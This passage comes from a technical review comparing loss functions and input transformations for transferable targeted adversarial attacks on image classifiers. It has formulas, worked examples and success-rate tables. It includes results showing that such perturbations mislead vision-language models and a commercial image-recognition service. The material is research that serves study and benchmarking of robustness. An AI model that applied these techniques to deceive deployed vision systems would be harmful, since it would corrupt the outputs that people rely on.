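The triplet term and the subtraction both reward a high target logit and a low original one. According to Zeng and colleagues, the triplet term pushes the logits away from the original class's label in the orthogonal direction, while the subtraction pushes them in the opposite direction.

A three-logit example can test this. Suppose the logits are 5 for "terrier" (the original class), 3 for "spaniel" and 1 for "teapot", and consider only the part of the triplet term that concerns the original class, $-D(z, e_y)$. A small downhill step on this part changes the logits in the proportions −0.05, +0.07 and +0.02. The step is perpendicular to the current logit vector (5, 3, 1), because $D$ ignores length, but not to the terrier label. It is 58 degrees from (−1, 0, 0), the direction exactly opposite the label, which the subtraction follows.

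So "orthogonal" correctly describes where the push leads, but not the push itself. The next table varies the terrier logit and keeps the other two at 3 and 1. The triplet values are unweighted, so their signs matter more than their size.

| Terrier logit | Push on it from the triplet term | Push on it from the subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.05 | −0.2 |
| 2 | −0.19 | −0.2 |
| 0 | none | −0.2 |
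| −2 | +0.19 | −0.2 |

The angular distance is greatest when the terrier logit is zero, because the logit vector is then perpendicular to the terrier label. The absolute value in $D$ means that the triplet term raises a negative terrier logit back towards zero. Zero is roughly the average logit in a real classifier, so the triplet term can at best reduce the original class's logit to about average, which Zeng and colleagues consider insufficient. The subtraction keeps pushing the logit below zero. Their distinction is correct in this sense, though the early cut-off is probably the larger practical difference.

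Their paper also omits the "1 −" from the distance in the triplet term, which reverses its sign, as in the thu-ml implementation. If their experiments used the printed formula, their results for Po+Trip may be too low.

### Suppressing ten more classes

The suppression attack runs for 200 iterations. For the first 150, it uses only the combined loss above. It then selects the ten highest-scoring competing classes on the image at that point and lowers their scores for the remaining 50 iterations, while still using the combined loss. The late start matters because the competitors change during the attack, and by then many of them resemble the target class.

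This resemblance makes it risky to push them down. If the target class is "bulbul", the surrogate recognises other birds such as "jay" partly by the same features, so a perturbation that weakens "jay" also tends to weaken "bulbul". Zeng and colleagues therefore remove the part of the new gradient that conflicts with the combined loss. Write $c$ for the gradient of the combined loss and $h$ for the gradient of the sum of the ten logits. The attack keeps only the component of $h$ that is perpendicular to $c$ and adds it with a weight of 0.5:

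$$h_\perp = h - \frac{h \cdot c}{\|c\|^2}\, c, \qquad \text{gradient used} = c + 0.5\, h_\perp$$

An image with only two pixels shows what this does. Suppose the gradient of the bulbul logit is (1, 0), and each of the ten competing birds has the gradient (0.6, 0.8), which points partly the same way. Leaving out the original class for simplicity, $c = (-1, 0)$ and $h = (6, 8)$. The projection works out as follows:

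$$h \cdot c = -6, \qquad \|c\|^2 = 1, \qquad h_\perp = (6, 8) + 6 \cdot (-1, 0) = (0, 8)$$

The gradient used is then $(-1, 0) + 0.5 \cdot (0, 8) = (-1, 4)$, and the attack moves in the opposite direction, $(1, -4)$. The table compares this step with two alternatives.

| Gradient used | Step | Change in "bulbul" | Change in each other bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined loss only, $c$ | (1, 0) | +1 | +0.6 |
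| All of the competitors' gradient, $c + 0.5h$ | (−2, −4) | −2 | −4.4 |
| Perpendicular part only, $c + 0.5h_\perp$ | (1, −4) | +1 | −2.6 |

Without the projection, the attack would lower the score of its own target class, because ten similar gradients, even at half weight, add up to more than the single gradient for "bulbul". The margin over the other birds would still grow, but "bulbul" would fall relative to every class that is not a bird, including the original one. With the projection, the score for "bulbul" rises exactly as much as before, and the scores for the other birds fall.

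This guarantee holds only for a step along the gradient itself, but the attack smooths the gradient, adds it to the momentum and takes the sign. In the two-pixel example, the sign step is (1, −1), which still raises "bulbul" by 1 but lowers the other birds by only 0.2. In a real image with hundreds of thousands of values, the added component can reverse the sign of some pixels that were helping the target class, so suppression may reduce progress toward that class. It also takes more time, because each of the last 50 iterations needs two gradients instead of one.

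### What suppression gained

The table gives targeted success rates (%) after 200 iterations for the 12 pairs of standard networks, with random target classes. Each cell lists the logit loss first and the suppression attack second.

| Surrogate | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 9.1 / 9.6 | – | 70.0 / 74.9 | 61.9 / 63.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 7.8 / 8.7 | 42.6 / 48.1 | – | 37.1 / 40.5 |
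| VGG-16 | 0.8 / 0.8 | 10.2 / 11.2 | 13.6 / 13.6 | – |
| Inception-v3 | – | 2.4 / 2.3 | 3.6 / 4.5 | 2.2 / 2.2 |

Zeng and colleagues' claim that their method wins by a large margin in almost all cases holds against cross-entropy but not against the logit loss. Against the logit loss, the average success rate rises only from 21.8% to 23.3%, and three of the 12 pairs account for most of the gain. The rate stays the same for three pairs and falls by one image in 1,000 for another. With the least likely class as the target, the average rises from 13.4% to 14.4%.

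Suppression helped somewhat more when three of the four networks served as surrogates and the fourth as the victim. The average success rate rose from 65.0% with the logit loss to 67.9% with suppression. The gain was largest with Inception-v3 as the victim, from 30.7% to 34.8%, and smallest with VGG-16, from 81.6% to 82.7%.

Zeng and colleagues also compared the attack with the trained TTP generators, using ten target classes and ResNet-50 as the surrogate. At the usual perturbation budget of 16, suppression reached 75.5% on DenseNet-121 and TTP reached 79.5%. On Inception-v3, suppression reached 13.5% and TTP 39.8%, so the paper's description of the two as comparable applies only to some victim models. At a budget of 4, suppression reached 15.0% on DenseNet-121 and TTP 1.3%. Iterative attacks in general share most of that lead, since the plain logit loss reached 12.6%.

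These results don't establish that suppression works by preventing the restoring effect. Showing that would require counting how often the victim model still outputs the original class, as Li and colleagues did for the triplet term. The tables also report results only for the two parts of the attack combined, so they don't show whether the gain comes from suppressing the original class or the ten others.

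In *Everywhere Attack* (2025), Zeng and colleagues applied the same attack to adversarially trained surrogates, where its effect was larger but less consistent. With a robust ResNet-18, the average success rate over four victims rose from 35.4% with the logit loss to 41.5%. With a robust ResNet-50, the rate on VGG-16 rose from 55.9% to 67.8%, but the rate on Inception-v3 fell from 26.1% to 21.4%. The gains may be larger because robust models rely more on features that are meaningful to people. If the victims share those features, the surrogate's strongest competing classes are more likely to be the victims' as well.

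### Fine-tuning the finished image in feature space

An attack can also weaken the original class in the network's intermediate layers, before the logits. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020), which introduced the classifier-based FDA attack, includes a variant called FDA+ms, for "minimize source". It raises the probability that the features come from the target class and lowers the probability that they come from the original class.

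Feature-space fine-tuning (FFT) has the same aim but doesn't require training any classifiers. It starts from an image that another attack has computed. The idea of improving a finished adversarial image goes back to the intermediate level attack (ILA), which Huang, Katsman and colleagues proposed in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (2019). ILA measures how the perturbation has changed the features at one chosen layer and then enlarges that change. It does not distinguish features that support the target class from features that changed for other reasons.

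FFT makes this distinction with aggregate gradients. The gradient of a class's logit with respect to a layer's features shows how much each feature supports that class. A single gradient also reflects quirks of the surrogate, so FFT averages the gradient over many copies of the image, each with random pixels masked out. Features that matter in most copies keep a high value, while accidental ones tend to cancel out. The technique comes from FIA, a 2021 attack that *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes as disrupting the features that dominate the decisions of different models.

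Using the formulas as *Two Heads Are Better Than One* restates them, the aggregate gradient for the target class is

$$\bar{\Delta}^{x', t} = \frac{1}{C} \sum_n \frac{\partial z_t(x' \odot M^n)}{\partial f_k}$$

Here $x'$ is the finished adversarial image, $M^n$ is the $n$-th random mask, $f_k$ stands for the features at layer $k$, and $C$ scales the result to length 1. FFT computes a second aggregate gradient, $\bar{\Delta}^{x, y}$, for the original class on the unmodified photograph $x$, where that class's features are most visible. It subtracts the second from the first with a weight of 0.2 and then changes the image to maximise the weighted sum of its features:

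$$\bar{\Delta} = \bar{\Delta}^{x', t} - 0.2\, \bar{\Delta}^{x, y}, \qquad \text{maximise } \sum \bar{\Delta} \cdot f_k$$

The table shows the subtraction for three invented features.

| Feature | Support for "teapot" | Support for "terrier" | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spout-like edge | 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Rounded outline | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Fur texture | 0 | 0.8 | −0.16 |

Fine-tuning strengthens the spout most and weakens the fur. It also strengthens the outline, but less than it would without the subtraction, because the outline supports both classes. The layer is in the middle of the network, for example at the end of the third of ResNet-50's four blocks. Features there are specific enough to distinguish objects but are usually thought to be less tied to one network than features in the final layers.

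Ten iterations are enough because the surrogate usually already assigns the starting image to the target class, and the weights stay fixed, so every step optimizes the same objective. That objective also contains no softmax, so it cannot saturate as cross-entropy does. Zeng, Chen and Peng (2024) add in *TA feature FT*, the notes to their published code, that fine-tuning uses a step size of one sixteenth of the budget, or 1 for the usual budget of 16. Ten steps can therefore move a pixel by at most 10, which adjusts the perturbation but cannot return a pixel already changed by the full 16 to its original value.

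Many more iterations might not help, since the weights are based on the starting image and become less accurate as the image changes. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* found that the images tend to oscillate around the edge of a flat region of the loss surface, so it averages them as the attack runs.

Zeng, Chen and Peng compared 200 ordinary iterations with 160 ordinary iterations followed by ten of fine-tuning, to keep the running time comparable. The 30 fewer iterations roughly offset the extra time needed for the masked copies. The next table gives the average targeted success rate (%) over the 12 pairs, calculated from the results in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*.

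| Starting attack | No fine-tuning | ILA | FFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 9.8 | 17.0 | 19.6 |
| Logit loss | 21.7 | 26.3 | 27.7 |
| Margin calibration | 21.3 | 28.2 | 29.1 |
| Suppression attack | 23.3 | 28.3 | 29.7 |

FFT improves on the logit loss by about 6 points, four times as much as suppression does. ILA achieves most of this improvement without using class labels, so the main benefit seems to come from working on intermediate features. Subtracting the original class can explain only part of the remaining 1 to 3 points, because FFT also differs from ILA in how it weights the target's features. But ILA moves the image away from the photograph's own features, so it may suppress the original class indirectly.

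The suppression attack leads the logit loss by 1.6 points before fine-tuning and 2.0 points after, so suppressing the original class in both the logits and the features is apparently not redundant. Fine-tuning cannot make up for a weak starting attack. Cross-entropy with FFT still does worse than the plain logit loss on average, though not for every pair. Zeng, Chen and Peng write that the strength of the final image depends mainly on the attack that produced it.

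FFT helps most on surrogate-victim pairs where attacks transfer poorly. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it raises the success rate of the logit loss from 9.1% to 15.8% on Inception-v3 and from 70.0% to 75.3% on DenseNet-121. On easier pairs it can reduce success. With the robust ResNet-50 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the victim, it lowered the rate from 78.6% to 76.0%.

### Clean feature mixup

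Clean feature mixup (CFM) brings competing classes into the surrogate's computation rather than adding a term to the loss, so the attack has to succeed despite their interference. In *Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples*, Byun, Kwon and colleagues (2023) observe that an attack may strengthen a few features intensely from early on, and that it fails if the victim is insensitive to those features. They wanted to compute each perturbation against two kinds of competitor, one that pulls the image back to its correct class and one that pulls it towards a wrong class other than the target.

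Optimising real competing perturbations would require extra backward passes. CFM imitates them with stored features:

1. The unmodified photographs pass through the surrogate once, in batches of 20, and the method stores their features at the deeper convolutional layers and the fully connected ones.
2. In every later pass, each of these layers becomes active with a probability of 10%.
3. An active layer shuffles the stored features among the 20 images and blends them into the current ones.

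For image $i$, with current features $f_i$ and stored features $f^c_{s_i}$ from a randomly chosen image $s_i$ in the batch, the blend is

$$f_i' = (1 - \alpha_i) \odot f_i + \alpha_i \odot f^c_{s_i}$$

The method draws a new mixing ratio $\alpha_i$ uniformly between 0 and 0.75 for each channel (one of the feature maps that a layer produces). The attack then computes the gradient of the ordinary logit loss through the altered network.

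If the shuffled features happen to be the image's own, a rearrangement shows what the blend does:

$$f_i' = f^c_i + (1 - \alpha_i) \odot (f_i - f^c_i)$$

The difference $f_i - f^c_i$ is the change that the perturbation has caused at this layer, and the blend keeps between 25% and 100% of it. This closely resembles the earlier model of the restoring effect, in which only a fraction of each change carried over to the victim.

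Spreading a perturbation's effect over many channels can make an attack more reliable. Suppose the attack succeeds if the target class's score rises by a total of 6. One perturbation raises the score by 12 through a single channel, and another raises it by 1 through each of 12 channels. The first fails whenever its one mixing ratio exceeds 0.5, which happens a third of the time. The second fails only about 2% of the time, because high and low ratios average out.

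In a batch of 20, however, an image receives its own features only one time in 20, so CFM mostly simulates attacks towards other classes. Byun and colleagues tested the two kinds of interference with a robust ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ten victim models that are hard to fool. The average success rate was 55.7% with only the image's own clean features and 61.9% with shuffled features. Increasing the batch size from 5 to 30, which reduces the chance of an image receiving its own features from 20% to about 3%, left the rate between 61.0% and 61.9%. Pulling the image back towards its original class is therefore useful but not essential.

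Every attack in the main comparison uses the logit loss, momentum and gradient smoothing. The baseline is resized diverse inputs (RDI), the variant that restores the image's original size. The other attacks include object-based diverse input (ODI) and Admix, which blends in other images at the pixel level. The table gives the average targeted success rate (%) on nine ordinary victim models, excluding the surrogate, and the time per image with ResNet-50.

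| Attack | ResNet-50 as surrogate | Inception-v3 as surrogate | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDI | 44.0 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| RDI with Admix | 53.5 | 9.2 | 9.7 |
| ODI | 66.0 | 21.7 | 9.1 |
| RDI with CFM | 72.0 | 32.9 | 3.7 |

The paper's own averages include the surrogate, on which nearly every attack succeeds. CFM raises them from 49.4% to 74.6% with ResNet-50 and from 14.2% to 39.2% with Inception-v3. With or without the surrogate in the average, the gain from Inception-v3 is remarkable, since none of the replacement losses achieved much with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. CFM takes only 13% more time than the baseline.

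CFM's lead over ODI is smaller on vision transformers. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the average success rate over five of them was 5.7% for RDI, 20.4% for ODI and 21.8% for CFM, and ODI did better than CFM on three of the five. CFM was also effective against networks trained to resist transferred attacks. On one group of these, trained on CIFAR-10 with the DVERGE method, it raised the success rate from 14.9% to 59.3%.

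In *Everywhere Attack*, Zeng and colleagues tested CFM alongside the suppression attack. The table gives average targeted success rates (%) after 200 iterations. The victim models are three of the standard networks and Swin, a vision transformer.

| Surrogate | Logit loss | Suppression attack | CFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 38.6 | 40.9 | 60.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | 24.2 | 26.6 | 51.6 |
| VGG-16 | 7.7 | 8.2 | 17.7 |
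| Inception-v3 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 12.7 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 46.0 | 49.7 | 64.9 |

With ordinary surrogates, CFM gains about 10 to 27 points over the logit loss, while suppression gains at most 2.4. With the robust ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Google's image recognition service returned the target class for 26 of 100 images with CFM and 6 with the logit loss.

Competition between classes is a less certain explanation for this success. The logit loss contains no competing logits, so it doesn't directly reward the attack for beating them. The interference can only change which features the gradient favours. Random changes to the features might do this without representing any particular class, much as random resizing does at the pixel level. Byun and colleagues partly address this with an ablation that replaces the stored clean features with the current features of the other attacked images, which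 mix signs of several classes. The average fell only from 61.9% to 59.2%. A test with random noise of the same size would separate the two explanations more clearly.

Later methods design the interference more deliberately. *Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup* (2024) combines the clean features with learned disturbances optimised against the current attack. To limit the extra computation, it updates the disturbances at random layers with momentum. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Inverse Target Gradient Competition*, compute an untargeted adversarial image alongside the targeted one and use its gradients to hinder the targeted attack. A second term draws the image into the target class's region of feature space and away from those of other classes. They report improvements of 16.1% on convolutional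 networks and 21.4% on vision transformers over earlier competition-based attacks.

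## How the losses compare under the same conditions

Papers that introduce a loss use different iteration counts, victims and baselines, so their gains are hard to rank. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (December 2024) offers a fairer comparison of five attacks, each run for 200 iterations on the 1,000 standard images with random target classes, the usual budget and all three additions to I-FGSM. The table gives each attack's targeted success rate (%), averaged over the three networks not used as the surrogate.

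| Attack | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 26.4 | 10.9 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Logit loss | 47.0 | 29.2 | 7.5 | 2.9 |
| Margin calibration | 47.7 | 28.7 | 6.7 | 2.0 |
| Suppression attack | 49.1 | 32.4 | 8.5 | 3.0 |
| Self-universality | 49.4 | 34.1 | 10.1 | 3.7 |

Cross-entropy does much worse than the other losses on every surrogate except Inception-v3, where all of them do poorly. The four newer attacks differ by only a few points. Margin calibration beats the logit loss on ResNet-50 but trails it on the other three surrogates. From Inception-v3 to ResNet-50, margin calibration does worse than cross-entropy (1.0% against 1.8%). When the surrogate is a robust ResNet-50, suppression overtakes self-universality, averaging 56.6% against 54.8%.

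With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, no attack reaches a 5% success rate on any victim model. A few exceed 5% when the target is the least likely class, as in the odd result described earlier, but even with the best loss, the attack fails on more than 90% of images.

Self-universality ranks first throughout, but besides its loss it adds a second input, an enlarged crop of the photograph that it also attacks at every iteration. Its rates here resemble those that Wei and colleagues obtained with the logit loss rather than with cross-entropy, so its 2.7-point lead over the plain logit loss may come from the extra input.

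### Averaging along fine-tuning

The same paper adds a third kind of fine-tuning to ILA and FFT. To counter the oscillation that occurs during FFT, averaging along fine-tuning (AaF) combines the successive images $x'_0, \dots, x'_{N-1}$ into one:

$$x'_{\text{avg}} = \frac{\sum_{i} \gamma^{N-1-i}\, x'_i}{\sum_{i} \gamma^{N-1-i}}, \qquad \gamma = 0.8, \quad N = 10$$

The printed formula omits the denominator, without which the pixel values would be more than four times too large. The last image gets 22% of the weight and the first gets 3%. Five warm-up steps precede the averaging to keep weak early images out of it. The result always stays within the perturbation budget, because an average of values within 16 of the original is also within 16 of it.

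The next table gives the average targeted success rate (%) over all 12 pairs.

| Attack | No fine-tuning | ILA | FFT | AaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 9.8 | 17.0 | 19.6 | 24.6 |
| Logit loss | 21.7 | 26.3 | 27.7 | 30.4 |
| Margin calibration | 21.3 | 28.2 | 29.1 | 31.4 |
| Suppression attack | 23.3 | 28.3 | 29.7 | 32.2 |
| Self-universality | 24.3 | 28.8 | 29.8 | 31.5 |

AaF narrows the gap between cross-entropy and the logit loss from 11.8 points to 5.8 and leaves the four newer attacks within 2 points of each other. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and VGG-16 as the target, it raises cross-entropy from 30.5% to 60.2%, almost as high as the logit loss without fine-tuning (61.9%). Cross-entropy with AaF beats the plain logit loss on seven of the 12 pairs, sometimes by a clear margin, as from DenseNet-121 to VGG-16 (50.3% against 37.1%). Cross-entropy with AaF does worse than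 the plain logit loss on all three pairs with VGG-16 as the surrogate.

Cross-entropy with AaF is really an attack that switches to a non-saturating objective for its last 15 steps, because the fine-tuning steps replace cross-entropy with an objective that has no softmax. So the fact that a few steps at the end can make up for a bad loss doesn't mean the loss hardly matters. The result does suggest that the earlier 160 iterations had brought the image to a useful starting point, and that the late iterations were less effective with cross-entropy than they could have been.

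It is less clear how much of AaF's advantage over FFT comes from averaging, because AaF also masks whole patches instead of single pixels, smooths the feature weights and takes five more steps. In a separate test that varied only $\gamma$, the best values were between 0.4 and 0.8, where zero means keeping only the last image. However, the test measured success on held-out networks that are also victims in the main experiments, so the choice of $\gamma$ was not independent of them.

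### Changing the input while keeping the loss

All of these attacks used diverse inputs with the usual small resizing. Other studies vary the input instead of the loss, so the two effects can be compared.

The Everywhere attack by Zeng and colleagues is based on the finding that the surrogate and victim detect the target class in different parts of the image. At each iteration, it divides the image into a 4 by 4 grid of blocks and picks nine at random. It makes a separate image from each chosen block by filling the remaining area with the dataset's average colour. The attack then pushes these nine images and the full one towards the same target class, so that many regions contain evidence for it. The attack can use any loss. The table gives targeted success rates (%) after 200 iterations, averaged over the four standard surrogates. For each surrogate, the victims are the other three networks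 and Swin, a vision transformer.

| Loss or attack | Alone | With Everywhere | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 7.9 | 20.9 | 13.0 |
| Logit loss | 18.2 | 28.0 | 9.8 |
| Margin calibration | 18.3 | 28.4 | 10.1 |
| Suppression attack | 19.5 | 29.2 | 9.7 |
| Self-universality | 20.9 | 28.6 | 7.7 |

Switching from cross-entropy to the logit loss gains about 10 points. Adding Everywhere to cross-entropy gains 13, and this combination beats the logit loss alone on three of the four surrogates. On the fourth, ResNet-50, it reaches 36.8%, against 38.6% for the logit loss. With Everywhere added to both, the logit loss still beats cross-entropy by 7 points, while the newer attacks with Everywhere are within about a point of one another.

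The input matters even more for universal perturbations. Zeng and colleagues repeated Zhao and colleagues' grey-image test for 100 target classes. On VGG-16, Everywhere raised the success rate from 19.2% to 61.5% with cross-entropy, but only from 64.9% to 70.5% with the logit loss. With Everywhere on DenseNet-121, cross-entropy (28.3%) slightly outperformed the logit loss (27.3%).

The comparison favors Everywhere in one respect, because Everywhere passes ten images through the surrogate at every iteration and the baseline passes only one. Averaging the gradient over several random copies of an image helps an attack by itself. When Liu and colleagues did this with object-based diverse input, ten copies per iteration raised average success on seven convolutional networks from 73.7% to 87.0%. A fairer baseline for Everywhere would use ten randomly resized copies of the full image.

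### A transformation built around scaling

S4ST, Liu and colleagues' method, replaces the usual resizing with much stronger changes. In most iterations it picks a scale factor between about 0.6 and 1.7. It shrinks the image and pads it with zeros if the factor is below 1, or crops a patch and enlarges it to full size if the factor is above 1. It also flips the image or alters its brightness, contrast, saturation or hue, and it divides the image into six blocks that it rescales separately.

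Every row of the next table uses cross-entropy with margin calibration as the loss, 900 iterations, and ResNet-50 as the surrogate model. The victim models are seven convolutional networks and seven vision transformers.

| Input transformation | Average targeted success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8 |
| Diverse inputs, customary range | 22.4 |
| Diverse inputs, wider range | 36.6 |
| S4ST, scaling only | 58.2 |
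| S4ST, scaling and blocks | 74.3 |
| S4ST, scaling with flips and colour changes | 76.8 |
| S4ST, complete | 83.0 |

With the loss held fixed, the success rate ranges from almost zero to 83%, and the complete method takes about as long to run as diverse inputs. Widening the resizing range alone adds 14 percentage points, more than the logit loss gained over cross-entropy in the 2024 comparison. The set-ups differ, so the comparison is inexact, but it means that most tests of losses used a weakly tuned transformation.

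Liu and colleagues tuned S4ST without using any victim model. On 50 images, they searched for the settings that best preserved the attacked image's target class on the surrogate after rotations, crops, colour changes and other simple alterations. They argue that earlier transformations succeeded partly because of feedback from the models on which they were later tested.

They argue that scaling works well because photographs show objects at many sizes and almost all vision models train on randomly resized crops, so different networks share a tolerance for changes of scale. To check this, they trained a ResNet-50 without such crops. Attacks computed on it transferred less well, and the network itself was harder to fool, but its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.1% to 69.0%.

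Liu and colleagues do not report the same experiment with other losses. They combined S4ST with the logit loss only on chest X-rays, where they compared transformations rather than losses, and they give no results for plain cross-entropy. They do report that specialised losses fail without a transformation, so a good loss is not enough by itself. A strong transformation may keep the surrogate uncertain enough that cross-entropy never saturates, in which case the choice of loss would matter little. It is equally possible that the 83% depends on margin calibration.

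### What the 2026 benchmark adds

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues tests five targeted objectives over 300 iterations, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Its published averages include results on the surrogate and on five defences. The table separates the surrogate from the seven ordinary victim models (three convolutional networks and four transformers). All figures are targeted success rates (%).

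| Objective | Surrogate | Average of seven victims | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Po+Trip | 100.0 | 6.4 | 11.6 |
| Logit loss | 57.2 | 14.6 | 14.8 |
| Logit calibration | 56.5 | 14.4 | 14.5 |
| FFT | 97.3 | 9.2 | 13.3 |
| Clean feature mixup | 99.1 | 47.6 | 37.7 |

The logit loss and logit calibration perform almost equally well, as in the other studies, and clean feature mixup again does far better. Wang and colleagues write that Po+Trip and FFT improve on the logit-based losses, but in their own figures both do worse on average, with or without the surrogate. The claim that attacks on intermediate features consistently beat attacks on the logits holds for clean feature mixup but not for FFT.

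The low success rates on the surrogate raise doubts about the benchmark's set-up. Zhao and colleagues found that the logit loss fooled ResNet-50 every time, but here it succeeds on only 57% of images. The network can't be the reason, since Po+Trip reaches 100% on the same surrogate. The logit loss's transfer rate is also lower than in *Two Heads Are Better Than One* on VGG-16 (22.8%, compared with 61.9%) but higher on Inception-v3 (19.4%, compared with 9.1%). Wang and colleagues leave each attack's detailed settings to their code, so the rows may differ in more than the objective. The benchmark also omits plain cross-entropy, so readers can't tell how much any newer loss improves on it.

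Its results for input transformations vary more widely. On the same seven victims, self-universality averages 5.4%, object-based diverse input 21.9% and Everywhere 54.0%. L2T, a transformation designed for untargeted attacks, averages 77.6% in the same table, higher than Everywhere, which Wang and colleagues call the state of the art.

None of the five objectives exceeds 1% success against the stronger defences: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and two methods that clean the image before classification. Comparing losses against these defences would need much stronger attacks than the benchmark contains.

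### Vision transformers and vision-language models

The choice of loss also matters when the victim models are transformers, though success rates start lower. In the supplement to *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, adversarial images computed on ResNet-50 reach the target class on four vision transformers in 3.1% of cases with cross-entropy, 9.5% with the logit loss and 12.1% with either margin calibration or suppression. AaF raises these rates to between 6.9% and 16.2%.

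The rates behind the average vary widely between transformers. With the logit loss, the rate is 2.7% on ViT-B/16 and 16.0% on Visformer. Zeng and colleagues noticed the same contrast but did not explain it. Visformer also contains convolutional layers, so its features may be closer to those of the surrogate.

Here, too, the transformation has a larger measured effect than the loss. In tests by Liu and colleagues, replacing diverse inputs with S4ST under the same loss raised the average success rate on seven transformers from 12.0% to 73.8%. It also made a transformer usable as the surrogate. Images computed on ViT succeeded 81.6% of the time on other transformers and 50.3% on convolutional networks, compared with zero without a transformation. When Weng and colleagues tried several losses with a transformer surrogate in 2023, none exceeded a 2% success rate after 20 iterations. The lack of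 a suitable transformation may have limited those attacks more than the losses did, but none of the later comparisons tests several losses on a transformer surrogate.

There is even less evidence for vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. Liu and colleagues tested four such models on adversarial images computed on ResNet-50, with 100 images for each of five target classes. Each model had to describe the image and then choose one of six labels: the original class, the target class and four random ones. The table gives the percentage of images for which the model chose the target class.

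| Victim | S4ST, one surrogate | S4ST, several surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4V Flash | 68.2 | 89.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 37.8 | 69.8 |
| Janus Pro 7B | 59.8 | 87.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 67.0 | 88.0 |

On unmodified images, Qwen3-VL never chose the target class, so the perturbations caused the errors. However, the format helps the attacker because the target class is always on the list and most of the other options are unrelated to the picture. Asking the model to describe the image freely would be a harder test. Gemini 1.5 Flash dates from 2024, and the results may not carry over to its successors. All these attacks used margin calibration, so they can't be used to determine which loss transfers best to a vision-language model.

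### Traps in comparing attacks

The number of iterations can reverse the ranking of two losses. In the test by Zhao and colleagues, Po+Trip led cross-entropy after 20 iterations but trailed it after 100. The studies above stop at 200, 300 or 900 iterations, and Liu and colleagues found that attacks with strong transformations in particular keep improving beyond 300. Short runs therefore favour attacks that improve quickly at the start and understate the performance of those with strong transformations.

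Every attack looks better when the surrogate and target have similar architectures, so a few easy pairs can dominate an average. In the 2024 comparison, two of the 12 pairs, ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 to VGG-16, account for half of the logit loss's total and almost two thirds of cross-entropy's. An improvement that helps only on hard pairs barely changes such an average. Including the surrogate in the average also distorts it, as the benchmark's figures for FFT show.

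The choice of target classes matters because cross-entropy performs worst on distant ones. It even beat the logit loss when the target was the class the model initially ranked second. With random targets, the logit loss does about 2.2 times as well as cross-entropy over the 12 pairs (21.7% against 9.8%), and with the least likely classes about 2.6 times as well (13.6% against 5.2%). Comparisons with trained generators usually use ten fixed classes, which are somewhat easier than random ones. The logit loss with Everywhere on ResNet-50 averages 53.9% on those ten and 49.7% on random targets.

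Some differences in results come from the test setup rather than the attack. Wang and colleagues point out that several studies test images with fractional pixel values, although a real attacker has to save the image to a file with whole-number values. They also recommend the newer ResNet weights from the torchvision software library, because stronger data augmentation has made those models more robust. Two papers can therefore both report results for "ResNet-50" but use networks that are not equally hard to attack.

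Many small gains rest on single runs. The group that proposed the suppression attack has published three success rates for the logit loss from VGG-16 to DenseNet-121, each after 200 iterations: 13.6% in 2023, 11.6% in 2024 and 12.8% in 2025. Some variation is normal because diverse inputs are random, and a rate near 12% on 1,000 images has a sampling error of about 1 point. A lead of 1 or 2 points over the logit loss on one pair of networks is no larger than the spread between these runs.
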